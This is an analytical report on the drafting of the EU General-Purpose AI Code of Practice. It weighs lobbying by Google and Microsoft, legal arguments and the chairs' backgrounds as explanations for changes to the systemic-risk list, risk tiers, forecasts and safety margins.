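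Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. But he thought they could still be a political problem, and wanted to know whether the consultants had declared them. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission's tender had ruled out "conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance". In June 2025 the two campaign groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They said the Commission had not responded to their criticism in April, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). On the public evidence, the consultants had a motive and an opportunity to please model providers, but there is no sign that they changed a provision.

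### Who saw the last text?

After comments on the third draft closed, the chairs kept working on text they had not published. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Paul Nemitz had retired that year from a senior post at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Both were well placed to hear about such access, but their article was an opinion piece arguing for a stricter Code, and they gave no source for the claim.

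Other evidence partly supports this claim. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, quotes a letter in which a group of MEPs complained to the Commission that it had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes, while "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft". The word "reportedly" shows that the MEPs were repeating what they had heard, and "most providers" is a wider group than a few American ones.

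Some governments were also discussing the text before Nemitz and Oueslati published their article. Goethe University Frankfurt lists meetings between Peukert and the governments of Germany, Italy and Finland on 25 and 27 June, each with the subject "Discussed final version". So it is fairly likely that providers saw a late text when civil society and Parliament had not, but the evidence that only US companies saw it is weak.

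Companies also had an official chance to discuss the final Code before it was published. Euronews (2025) reported on 27 June that the AI Office would hold a workshop the following week on the final Code and the "benefits of signing the Code". A timeline by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) puts a meeting of the AI Board, a provider workshop and a joint closing event between 30 June and 3 July. By 7 July, civil society groups and academics outside these meetings knew enough about the final version to object to its limits on public transparency, according to MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025). The Commission published the Code three days later.

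Early access to the text mattered most if providers could still change it. A workshop meant to persuade companies to sign suggests that the text was nearly finished, but *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that MEPs protested on 9 July against the "last-minute removal" of public transparency and other elements. Providers' reaction might explain the removal if they read a version that still contained those elements, but not if the chairs had already cut them. Dated versions of the text from May and June would settle this, but the Commission has not published any.

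The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, gives a more favourable account of the overall process. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, report that experts from the working groups found the Commission open at the start and much less so from around the third draft. They still conclude that the Commission managed the drafting skilfully "for the most part". This is consistent with the campaign groups' findings, because the Commission could have kept all participants well informed in the autumn while giving providers better access to the chairs. The account is only partly independent of those findings, because Torchio and Goodger take the point about privileged access from Corporate Europe Observatory and thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, two organisations whose staff the campaign groups had also quoted.

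Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found that its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. Admitting more participants would not have solved that problem.

### From access to influence

Even if providers had the best access to the drafters, that access cannot by itself explain why some provisions became stricter and others looser. Providers had workshops in every round, yet the chairs tightened the rules on Framework reviews and model security in the second draft.

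The chairs and companies also exchanged information in the workshops. If a chair asked a company how it tests models and then dropped an unworkable measure, the chair was responding to a fact that an independent engineer might just as well have supplied. Companies could also apply pressure by refusing to sign the Code, and the US government was making its own complaints about it. Those pressures would have remained even if the AI Office had cancelled every provider workshop.

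Access did not get companies everything they asked for either. On the day the Code came out, CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, still called it a "disproportionate burden" (*AI Act*, 2025). Andrews reports that the association welcomed some streamlining of the safety measures but thought the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had become worse. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei had protested that Parliament was shut out of the final draft, but he said MEPs had secured important provisions in it on fundamental rights and copyright. Both he and the association had audiences to please, which may have shaped what they said.

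Unequal access affects how to read the rest of the evidence. Civil society groups and rightsholders made most of their requests in writing, which later readers may be able to find. A provider could make its request aloud in a closed workshop whose minutes other participants say they never received. The lack of a published company submission matching a change is therefore only weak evidence that companies did not ask for it.

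## Why did discrimination and other rights risks leave the mandatory list?

The first two drafts of the Code included large-scale illegal discrimination in the list of systemic risks that providers must assess in their most advanced models. The chairs took it off the mandatory list in March 2025, as Google and Microsoft had requested, and left it off in the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a win for the two companies. But the chairs also had a legal argument, and traces of it appear in the second draft, which they wrote before either company could comment on that draft.

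### The list in four texts

All four texts have a class of risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess, and a looser class.

| Text | Risks every provider must assess | Other risks named | Duty towards the other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Major accidents, privacy infringements, surveillance, harm to fundamental rights, democracy, the environment and more | Signatories "may identify" them |
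| Second draft | Cyber offence; CBRN risks; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Infrastructure failures, privacy infringements, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and more | Signatories "commit to considering" them |
| Third draft | Cyber offence; CBRN risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Risks to public health, safety and security, to fundamental rights (now including non-discrimination) and to society | Consider them if foreseeable; assess them further only if specific to high-impact capabilities |
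| Final text | The same four | Five broad types, with non-discrimination among the examples | List possible risks, analyse them and decide which are systemic |

The chairs first cut the mandatory list from six risks to five without dropping any, by moving automated AI research under loss of human oversight. The next cut, to four, removed discrimination.

Corporate Europe Observatory dates the split between the two classes of risk to the second draft, but *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) correctly says it was there from the start. In the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, Signatories "will treat" six risks as systemic and "may identify" others. The split therefore can't have been a response to company complaints about a published draft. Providers had met the chairs that October, but there is no sign that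 they proposed the split.

The second draft committed signatories to considering the additional risks, which the first draft had only left them free to do. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 told Corporate Europe Observatory's investigators that this second tier of risks was optional for providers. That describes the first draft better than the second, although even under the second a provider could consider a risk and conclude that it was not systemic.

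Most rights risks were never on the mandatory list. Privacy was in the looser class in every version. In the first draft, the chairs asked how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and in the second they put both among the additional risks. Discrimination was the only rights risk with its own mandatory entry.

Part of another entry was dropped earlier, with less protest. The first draft's entry on persuasion and manipulation also covered "large-scale disinformation or misinformation", with loss of trust in the media as one example. The second draft kept election interference and manipulation campaigns but removed misinformation. A model that gave millions of people wrong answers without anyone trying to manipulate them no longer clearly fell under a mandatory risk.

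The chairs had also narrowed the discrimination entry before they removed it. In its submission on the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights organisation, asked them to broaden the entry and drop the term "large-scale". The chairs kept the term and added exclusions for lawful expression and for the intentional misuse of models. They had little time, so this may not have been a considered refusal, but they had narrowed the entry before Google and Microsoft saw the second draft.

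### What changed in March 2025

The third draft kept four risks on the mandatory list in Appendix 1.1 and put the others in Appendix 1.2, whose title describes them as risks "for potential consideration". Providers had to consider any of these that were reasonably foreseeable, but were to select one for further assessment only if it was specific to their model's high-impact capabilities.

The change also affected how providers classified risks and what outside assessors had to examine. For each mandatory risk, a provider had to define risk tiers, which are levels of danger, and say which tier would be unacceptable. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues quote the chairs' summary of changes in the draft's Safety and Security section, which states that tiers had become "mandatory only for selected systemic risks" and optional for others. CDT, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark*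 (2025), points out that outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified. If a provider left out discrimination, the Code did not require an assessor to question the omission.

According to CDT, the chairs acknowledged that the risks in the looser class were serious but wrote that these were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They did not attribute the change to any group of stakeholders.

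### What Google and Microsoft asked for

In confidential papers to Member States, which Corporate Europe Observatory saw, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move to the optional risks. The second draft uses that exact phrase as the entry's heading, so the companies were almost certainly responding to that draft and not to the first.

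The match between the companies' request and the change is fairly distinctive. Of the five risks on the mandatory list, the companies asked the drafters to demote discrimination, and the next draft demoted only that one.

The identical wording shows only that the two companies coordinated with each other. They sent their papers to governments, so the request still had to reach the chairs through the AI Board, the survey or a provider workshop. No public record shows that it reached them by any of these routes.

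The request, as the investigators describe it, also explains only part of the change. Google and Microsoft wanted discrimination moved into the class of risks with looser rules. The chairs moved it, but they also loosened the rules for that class, which weakened the protections for privacy and the other additional risks. The companies may have asked for this elsewhere, but the reported passage doesn't include such a request.

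Not all companies were pleased with the resulting list. Two days after the third draft came out, Hugging Face complained that the chairs had chosen to "enshrine two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk". The chairs had taken discrimination off the mandatory list, as Google and Microsoft wanted, but they had not let the industry decide the whole list.

### The legal explanation

The legal test for systemic risk is in Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which the chairs reprinted in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

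On a narrow reading, a risk is not specific to those capabilities if weaker models pose it just as much. Only a very capable model can help a novice build a biological weapon, but much simpler software can turn down job applicants because of their sex.

The chairs do seem to have believed this reading. In July 2025, those responsible for the safety chapter called the link to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They urged the Commission to announce that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier, and said they had dealt with "challenging legal constraints". Their immediate concern was to keep the number of companies covered between 5 and 15. They did not mention discrimination, but their reasoning applies directly to it.

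The second draft, from December 2024, shows signs of the same thinking. The chairs rewrote the manipulation entry to cover manipulation "specific to high-impact capabilities of models", which repeats the legal test almost word for word, but they described discrimination as a risk from "model propensities". Elsewhere in the draft they distinguished propensities, which are a model's tendencies, from capabilities, which are what it can do. The Act's definition mentions only capabilities. So of the two entries dealing with rights, the one on discrimination was easier to challenge under the legal test.

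But the law did not change between December and March. The second draft also lists the considerations the chairs used to choose the five mandatory risks, and the first is that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The chairs kept discrimination on the list when they applied this test in December, then removed it when they applied the same test in March. The legal argument explains how they could justify the removal, but not why they changed their minds. They could have been persuaded by companies' comments, advice from the AI Office's lawyers or their own closer reading of the law.

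Critics thought the narrow reading was wrong in any case. CDT argued that systemic risk should depend on the scale of a model's impact as well as its new capabilities, because a model that thousands of products rely on spreads its biases to all of them. This argument makes sense as policy but fits the definition of systemic risk less well. The definition includes reach as one way for a risk to have a significant impact, but it still requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

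Recital 110 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, is better evidence for the critics because it names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues add that the legislators took the recital almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI. Caroli was in a position to know, having worked on the Act as a European Parliament staffer. A recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot override it. The borrowing could also count against the critics, since legislators who copied the list may never have checked each item against their own definition.

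CDT also argued that discrimination could pass even the narrow test. It cited research on African American English in which larger models processed the dialect better but their output was more prejudiced against it. If some prejudices grow with a model's capabilities, it is too broad to claim that discrimination is unrelated to frontier capabilities. The finding concerns one dialect, so it is a stronger reason to assess the risk than to treat every form of discrimination as systemic.

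Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues used the Chinese company DeepSeek to illustrate the possible effect of the narrow reading. Judging by DeepSeek's statements, its R1 model fell below the Act's computing threshold, but the AI Office could still designate it as a systemic-risk model on other criteria, including how many people use it. Under the third draft, the Office could therefore bring a model under the rules partly because of its reach, and the provider could then set aside a risk because it came from that reach rather than from the model's capabilities.

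### Could other explanations account for it?

Another of the chairs' considerations in the second draft was that providers must be able to assess the risk meaningfully. This is difficult for discrimination because whether a biased model breaks the law depends on how it is used. Both examples in the second draft's entry, automated decision systems and downstream applications, concern what happens after the model leaves the provider. However, the chairs had allowed for risks that a provider can assess but not mitigate, and loss of control stayed on the list although it is much harder to measure than bias. The difficulty of assessment is therefore unlikely to have been the main reason for removing discrimination.

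The chairs' stated reason, that other laws deal better with these risks, is related but separate. CDT went through those laws one by one and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems require a company that builds, say, hiring software to manage the risks it can reasonably reduce through the software's design. If the bias comes from a model it bought, there may be little it can do.
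- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies designated as gatekeepers and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.
- The GDPR protects personal data, but how it applies to AI models was still under discussion.

CDT also noticed that the third draft required providers to document how they looked for biases in their training data, but not to share that documentation with the companies building on their models. The chairs were leaving downstream companies to deal with discrimination while letting providers withhold some of the information those companies would need.

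These are good objections to the policy, but they don't show that the chairs' reason was a pretext, because the chairs could sincerely have overestimated the other laws. Corporate Europe Observatory says that big technology firms have long sought to shift responsibility to downstream companies. The chairs' argument and the firms' interests therefore both favored removing these risks from the mandatory list, which makes it hard to tell which led to the change.

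The AI Office's note of 19 December 2024 raised the possibility of moving the list into its own guidelines, but the list stayed in the Code. The note applied to every risk on the list, so it cannot explain why the chairs demoted only discrimination. It does show that the Office was already concerned about a uniform legal meaning of systemic risk before any company could have commented on the second draft. That concern gave the Office reason to press the chairs to stay close to the definition, but it is not known whether it did so on discrimination.

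The political mood had also changed. In February 2025, between the two drafts, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. This came a week after criticism from Meta and Google. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that someone at the civil society workshop on 24 March spoke of the need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation, but the Chatham House Rule prevented them from saying who. The remark would be important only if it came from a chair or an official rather than another participant. Lazaro Cabrera and Harris belonged to the working groups and opposed the change, so they are not neutral witnesses to the motives behind it.

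There is moderate evidence that Google and Microsoft contributed to the removal of discrimination from the mandatory list. They specifically requested it, and the chairs made the change in the next draft without crediting them. There is only weak evidence that discrimination would have stayed on the list without their request. The AI Office and the chairs were already using a legal test that discrimination met poorly, so they may already have been inclined to remove it. The legal test better explains the wider loosening of the second class of risks, because the chairs wrote it into the conditions for selecting those risks.

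### The protests

CDT published its analysis opposing the change on 18 March, a week after the draft appeared. About a week later, eight current and former MEPs, including lead negotiators of the AI Act, wrote to Virkkunen to express their "great concern". According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the MEPs explained that systemic risks can result from a model's large-scale adoption as well as from its high-impact capabilities.

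The MEPs could speak with some authority about what Parliament had wanted. But the Act was a compromise with the Member States, and its negotiators have a stake in how its wording is interpreted. Their letter is stronger evidence that the narrow reading was contested than that it was wrong.

Civil society participants sent Virkkunen their own joint letter, which CDT published as *Joint Letter CSO CoP* (2025) and the children's rights organisation 5Rights Foundation published as *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025). The participants said that if rights risks were optional, outside assessments would cover less, and providers could refuse to tell downstream companies about a risk by saying that they had not selected it. They also said the Code would be a poor model for future technical standards, because it mentioned fundamental rights only for information and did not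 direct anyone to investigate them.

That last objection could matter for longer than the others. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs described the Code as a possible bridge to a harmonised European standard. If its drafters start from the Code's list, a risk that is optional in the voluntary Code could remain optional in the standard.

The critics were not fully independent of one another. Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European branch, and the civil society groups cited press coverage of the MEPs' letter in their own letter. There were therefore fewer separate judgments than protests. Still, people who had negotiated the law and people who had taken part in the drafting raised the same objection with the Commission.

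Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, went further and left the process. Corporate Europe Observatory reports the departure in half a sentence, describing the organisation's concerns as deepfakes, propaganda and the systematic production of inaccurate information by language models. These overlap with misinformation, which the chairs had dropped from the mandatory list in December, so the removal of discrimination may not have been the organisation's main grievance.

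Other groups considered leaving too. An anonymous civil society representative told the investigators that by staying they let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result, but feared that the minimum requirements would become even weaker if they left. A walkout draws attention to a flawed process, but a group that has left can no longer answer the survey or question the chairs.

### What the final text gave back

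Discrimination did not return to the mandatory list in July. Appendix 1.4 of the final text names the same four specified systemic risks as the third draft, published in March. But the chairs rewrote the process for finding other risks and made it stricter.

Under the final Code, Signatories must compile a list of risks that could come from their model and be systemic. They work from five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they "will draw upon" include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and information, child sexual abuse material and democratic processes. They must then analyse the nature and sources of the listed risks and identify which are systemic. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also describes compiling this list as a requirement. The third draft had offered the same kinds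 of risk for "potential consideration".

The treatment of risk tiers also improved. For every systemic risk it identifies, a provider must define measurable tiers or, if tiers don't suit the risk, other criteria for deciding whether it is acceptable. Only the four specified risks always require tiers. A provider that identifies discrimination as a systemic risk must therefore say how much would be unacceptable, which the March text had left more open.

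Several smaller provisions also mention rights. As in the second draft, providers must treat a model's tendency toward discriminatory bias as a potential source of systemic risk. The list of capabilities now includes those that "could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", an item missing from the second draft. This addition helps answer the objection that rights risks have nothing to do with capabilities. The specified risk of harmful manipulation includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, so a small part of the discrimination problem is back on the mandatory list under that heading.

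The main obstacle remains in Appendix 1.2 of the final text, where the first of three essential characteristics of a systemic risk is that it be specific to high-impact capabilities. Reach is only a contributing characteristic. A provider can put discrimination on its initial list, analyse it, conclude that less advanced models discriminate just as much, and drop it. The critics won a duty for providers to look into rights risks, but the provider still makes the first decision on whether those risks are systemic.

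The partial retreat was probably a response to the protests, since it came in the next version of the text and went in the direction that the MEPs and civil society groups had asked for. The evidence is moderate, because the chairs did not explain the change and the five types come straight from Article 3(65), so they could have been the result of a legal tidy-up unrelated to the protests. The MEPs and civil society groups made much the same request, so any credit belongs to them jointly.

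Reporters Without Borders may also have influenced the final text, but the evidence is too weak to attribute the wording to it, particularly as it had walked out. The second draft listed a tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up. The final text adds tendencies "to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information", which is close to what a press freedom organisation would worry about.

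### A biased hiring model under each text

Suppose a company has trained a model above the Act's computing threshold, and the company's tests suggest that the model scores job applicants lower when their names sound foreign. The company expects thousands of employers to use the model through hiring software.

Under the first draft, a company with these test results would have had to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. It would have worked out how the bias could lead to harm and how likely that harm was, run evaluations, and sorted the bias into tiers of severity, including one it considered intolerable without safeguards. The draft asked companies to specify the risks "particularly relevant" to their model, which left some room to argue that discrimination wasn't one of them, but this company could hardly have made that argument.

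The second draft fits the case even more closely, because one of its examples was a model that passes discriminatory patterns on to many downstream systems. The company would have had to define and justify the level at which the risk became unacceptable, and describe mitigations for each tier. The entry would not have covered an employer deliberately instructing the model to reject foreigners, because that would have been intentional misuse.

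Under the third draft, the company would have had to answer two questions, one about whether the risk was foreseeable and one about high-impact capabilities. The risk was clearly foreseeable, since the company's own tests had revealed it. But the company could have answered the second question by showing that its older and smaller models had the same bias. It would then not have had to assess discrimination any further as a systemic risk. If it had chosen to do so anyway, it would not have had to define risk tiers.

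Under the final text, the company can hardly leave discrimination off its initial list, because it has to consider relevant information about its own model. It must examine the model's bias and how many people the model could affect, and then faces the same question about capabilities. If it decides the risk is systemic, it has to develop scenarios, run evaluations, estimate probability and severity, and hold back the release until the risk is acceptable.

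If it decides otherwise, the assessment stops there, but the company must record its key decisions and show them on request to the AI Office, which can then challenge the conclusion. If the model later leads to a serious breach of EU equality law, the company will probably have to report it within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, even though it had decided before release that discrimination was not a systemic risk.

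## How much came from the chairs and from AI safety researchers?

The four risks that stayed on the mandatory list all had entries in the first draft, before companies or campaigners had a text to comment on. Much of the rest of the safety chapter was also in that draft, including written company policies, tiers of danger and conditions for halting a release. Several of the chairs had worked on AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of what looks like successful lobbying by safety researchers may therefore be the chairs' own drafting. Some of it was also in the Act or in companies' published policies before the chairs were appointed.

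### The first draft as a baseline

The November 2024 text was the first draft, so nothing in it can be a response to comments on an earlier one. In their conclusion to the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs wrote that they had drawn on a review of existing best practice, the public consultation, responses from the provider workshop, several international agreements and, "most importantly, the AI Act itself". The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that providers could already contribute at the October workshop, so this baseline may already reflect their input.

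The Act gave the drafters little to copy. Article 55(1) sets out the duties for models with systemic risk in four short points. Recital 114, which the chairs quoted in a footnote, adds that providers should, for example, put risk-management policies in place, monitor models after release and take measures throughout a model's life. That is a fair basis for the Safety and Security Framework, but it contains no tiers or forecasts.

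The chairs modelled the tiers on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In the first draft, the chairs asked for at least one tier at which risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The evidence for this borrowing is strong because the chairs named the commitments among their sources. They changed "intolerable" to "unacceptable" in December.

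One figure in the drafts may also have come from company policies. The first draft gave the example of reassessing a model during training at every four-fold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 used the same interval. The second draft changed the example to "every two- to four-fold increase", and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 used a two-fold interval. The chairs didn't cite either policy for the figure, and two and four are common numbers, but the match with the two best-known policies is moderate evidence that the chairs read what companies had published. It doesn't show that companies lobbied for the figure. The final text mentions training compute as one possible trigger and gives no figure.

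### Who the nine safety chairs were

In a July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the nine described themselves as "independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia, and policymaking". That is accurate, but they are quite different from one another.

Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical mitigation, is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner. In 2023 he signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also chaired the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. One of his vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera, runs the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, and was a lead writer of that report. The other, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had advised the UK's technology secretary and helped set up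 the UK's AI Safety Institute.

Matthias Samwald, who led the group on risk assessment, works on AI in medicine at the Medical University of Vienna. His vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, and Alexander Zacherl, a systems designer who had worked at DeepMind and the UK institute. Marietje Schaake, who led the group on governance, spent ten years in the European Parliament and is best known for arguing that technology companies have taken over powers that belong to democratic governments. Her vice-chairs were Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher in computer science at Stanford, and Markus Anderljung, policy director at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

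Not all nine were safety researchers, and Schaake's published worries were mostly about corporate power. But people who took catastrophic risk seriously were well represented, especially in Bengio's group.

According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office chose the chairs for independence, "including absence of financial interests", along with expertise, experience and a balance of gender and geography. The independence rule excluded people with a financial stake in the outcome but allowed chairs with firm opinions about it, and it would be hard to find an expert without any. It also allowed a chair to work for an organisation that campaigned or did research on the same questions.

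The chairs said how they would use their discretion. One drafting principle in November was that measures should be stricter for "more significant risks or uncertain risks of severe harm". Including uncertain risks was a choice, since a drafter could reasonably have decided that they deserve lighter rules until better evidence arrives. In December the chairs added a recital on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific data is no reason to ignore a risk, and they kept it in the final text.

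### Four provisions in four texts

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text | Closest earlier source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Inability to control powerful autonomous models | Renamed "loss of human oversight"; adds evasion and deception | Old name restored; adds self-replication and resistance to changed goals | Humans can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Recital 110 of the Act, Bletchley Declaration |
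| Automated AI research | Separate mandatory risk | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | One possible cause of loss of control | Company policies; partly Recital 110 |
| Forecasts | When a model will trigger risk indicators | When a model will reach each tier not yet reached | The same, only for tiers that depend on capabilities | When a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | OpenAI's policy |
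| Safety margins | None | "Considerable" margin when using test results | "Sufficiently wide" margin, in numbers where possible | "Appropriate" margin when deciding whether risk is acceptable | Anthropic's policy, engineering practice |

**Loss of control** is in the Code because of the Act. Recital 110 refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that governments had agreed in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. The topic was already on the summit's agenda before the declaration. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) named misuse, loss of control and societal harms as its subjects. The final Code cites Recital 110 as a basis for its mandatory list. Any drafters who followed the recital would have had to address the risk in some way, even if they thought it far-fetched.

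The chairs decided how to describe the feedback. The second draft introduced the name "loss of human oversight", and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* restored the earlier one "following stakeholder feedback that the original label was clearer". That explanation comes from a series of notes headed "Summary of changes from the second draft". The notes appear in the draft's detailed Safety and Security Section but not in its list of Commitments, so the chairs' stated reasons cover two rounds of changes to the safety and security rules instead of one. The evidence that feedback restored the name is strong, but the chairs didn't say whose feedback it was.

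The name affects what readers expect the definition to cover. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, the 2025 International AI Safety Report separates active from passive loss of control. In the passive kind, people stop supervising AI properly because its decisions are too fast or opaque, or because they trust it too much. "Loss of human oversight" would have been a good name for this kind. But nearly all the causes listed in the final definition are of the active kind, such as deception, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. The level of human oversight appears separately, as one of many potential sources of risk.

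Companies have since adopted the definition. One company's *Safety and Security Framework* from August 2025, hosted by the AI evaluator METR, repeats the definition's opening sentence word for word. Someone who compared the two documents without checking the dates could easily conclude that the company had supplied the Code's wording.

**Automated AI research**, or using AI to develop better AI, had less basis in the Act. Recital 110 mentions models "training other models", but not the first draft's main concern that automation could "greatly increase the pace of AI development" and make it unpredictable. Companies had gone further than the Act. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 listed machine-learning research as one of four areas in which models could become dangerous, and Anthropic added a threshold for it in October 2024, a month before the first draft.

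In December, the chairs merged the entry into loss of human oversight without explaining why. Their note on the list says they had "clarified that model capabilities are not risks in themselves". That may be the reason, because the ability to do research is a capability and losing control is a harm. This explanation fits the text better than lobbying does. The capability stayed on the list of risk sources in every later version.

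The move still narrowed what the Code covered. The second draft kept the worry about acceleration, and the third referred to models emerging unpredictably "without adequate risk mitigations". The final text in July kept only the phrase "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems", as something from which loss of control may emerge. Suppose a company's researchers use a model to work five times faster while keeping full control of it. The first draft explicitly covered that case. Under the final text, the company would have to describe the model's use in developing other models in its Model Report, but it could argue that the mandatory risk, loss of control, didn't arise because nobody had lost the ability to shut the model down.

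**Forecasts** are harder to derive from the Act. Its closest provision requires a provider to notify the Commission when it knows that a model will meet the condition for systemic risk, but that duty concerns a model already in preparation. OpenAI's 2023 policy is a better match. In it, the company said it would forecast how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare safeguards. The chairs took this internal practice and required companies to write it down and justify it to a regulator.

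The duty was already in the first draft, where Sub-Measure 9.4 required "best effort estimates of timelines". It is sometimes credited to the second draft, whose Measure 4.4 called for companies to state when they expected to reach each risk tier. Comments on the first draft may have improved the provision but can't have created it.

The forecasting requirement then shrank twice. In March the chairs limited the forecasts to tiers that depended on specific capabilities, and let companies pool their estimates through industry groups. They explained that stakeholders had found outcomes, such as widespread economic damage, harder to predict than capabilities. This is strong evidence that feedback caused the change, and the objection was sensible and might have come from a forecaster as readily as from a company. The requirement shrank again in July, without explanation. For example, a company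 might have defined four tiers for cyberattacks, with its best model at the first. In December 2024 it would have had to estimate when its models would reach the second, third and fourth. The final text requires it to estimate only when they will go beyond the first.

The final text does contain a fuller request than the second draft for the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. The AI Office may well find a forecast of one step, with its reasoning, more useful than three bare dates. But a one-step forecast gives less warning about the most dangerous tier, and that warning was presumably the purpose of requesting forecasts.

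**Safety margins** were the only one of the four provisions missing from the first draft. Using a margin means treating a model as dangerous somewhat before tests show that it is, in case the tests missed something or the model improves after release. Engineers build similar margins into bridges, and Anthropic's 2023 policy included a safety buffer measured in computing power. The chairs had already raised the underlying concern in November, when they asked companies to minimise the risk "of under-estimating capabilities".

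Because the provision first appeared in December, comments on the first draft could have prompted it. In their note on that Commitment, the chairs say they made most changes in response to requests to clarify key terms, and they don't mention margins. There is no good evidence either way, so the provision's origin remains unclear.

The safety margin requirement had become broader by July, although the adjectives describing the margin seem to weaken, from "considerable" to "sufficiently wide" to "appropriate". In March the chairs also allowed qualitative margins, explaining that setting margins was "still a developing practice". The July version applies the margin when companies decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It also requires them to allow for the possibility that users or the model itself might defeat safeguards, and to describe the margin to the AI Office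 in the Model Report. Whether the July text is more demanding in practice than the December text depends on how strictly the regulator applies it.

### The chairs' own research in the text

Some less prominent passages give better evidence of the chairs as authors. The third draft lists "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" among the mitigations that companies could consider, and the final text keeps the phrase. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper that Bengio co-wrote, uses the same phrase in its abstract and proposes AI systems whose safety could be checked mathematically. Bengio chaired the group responsible for that part of the Code, and no company was offering such guarantees. The distinctive wording makes this about as clear a sign of a chair's influence as the drafts contain, although the provision is not binding.

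The next item in the March list, on infrastructure for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", has a similar background. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a January 2025 paper by Rajkumar, Anderljung and others, is about shared technical systems for managing how AI agents behave and interact. The connection is looser here because other people were writing about the same subject.

The broader design also resembles the proposals in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper co-written by Anderljung, a vice-chair. The paper proposed that developers assess risks before release, let outsiders examine their models, use the assessments to decide whether to release, and keep monitoring afterwards. All four measures are in the first draft. But the co-authors included people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it is difficult to attribute these ideas to safety researchers rather than to industry. Many of the people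 involved had moved between the two.

The drafts also drew on Bengio's international report. In December the chairs said that when choosing risks they considered, among other things, whether major international frameworks recognised them, and they named the report's interim edition as one of four examples. At least three of the thirteen, Bengio, Privitera and Rishi Bommasani from the transparency group, had helped to write that edition. The report had an international panel behind it, so it was more than their private opinion, but it wasn't independent confirmation of the chairs' choices. The third draft took its definitions of "fully open" and "open-weight" models from the 2025 edition.

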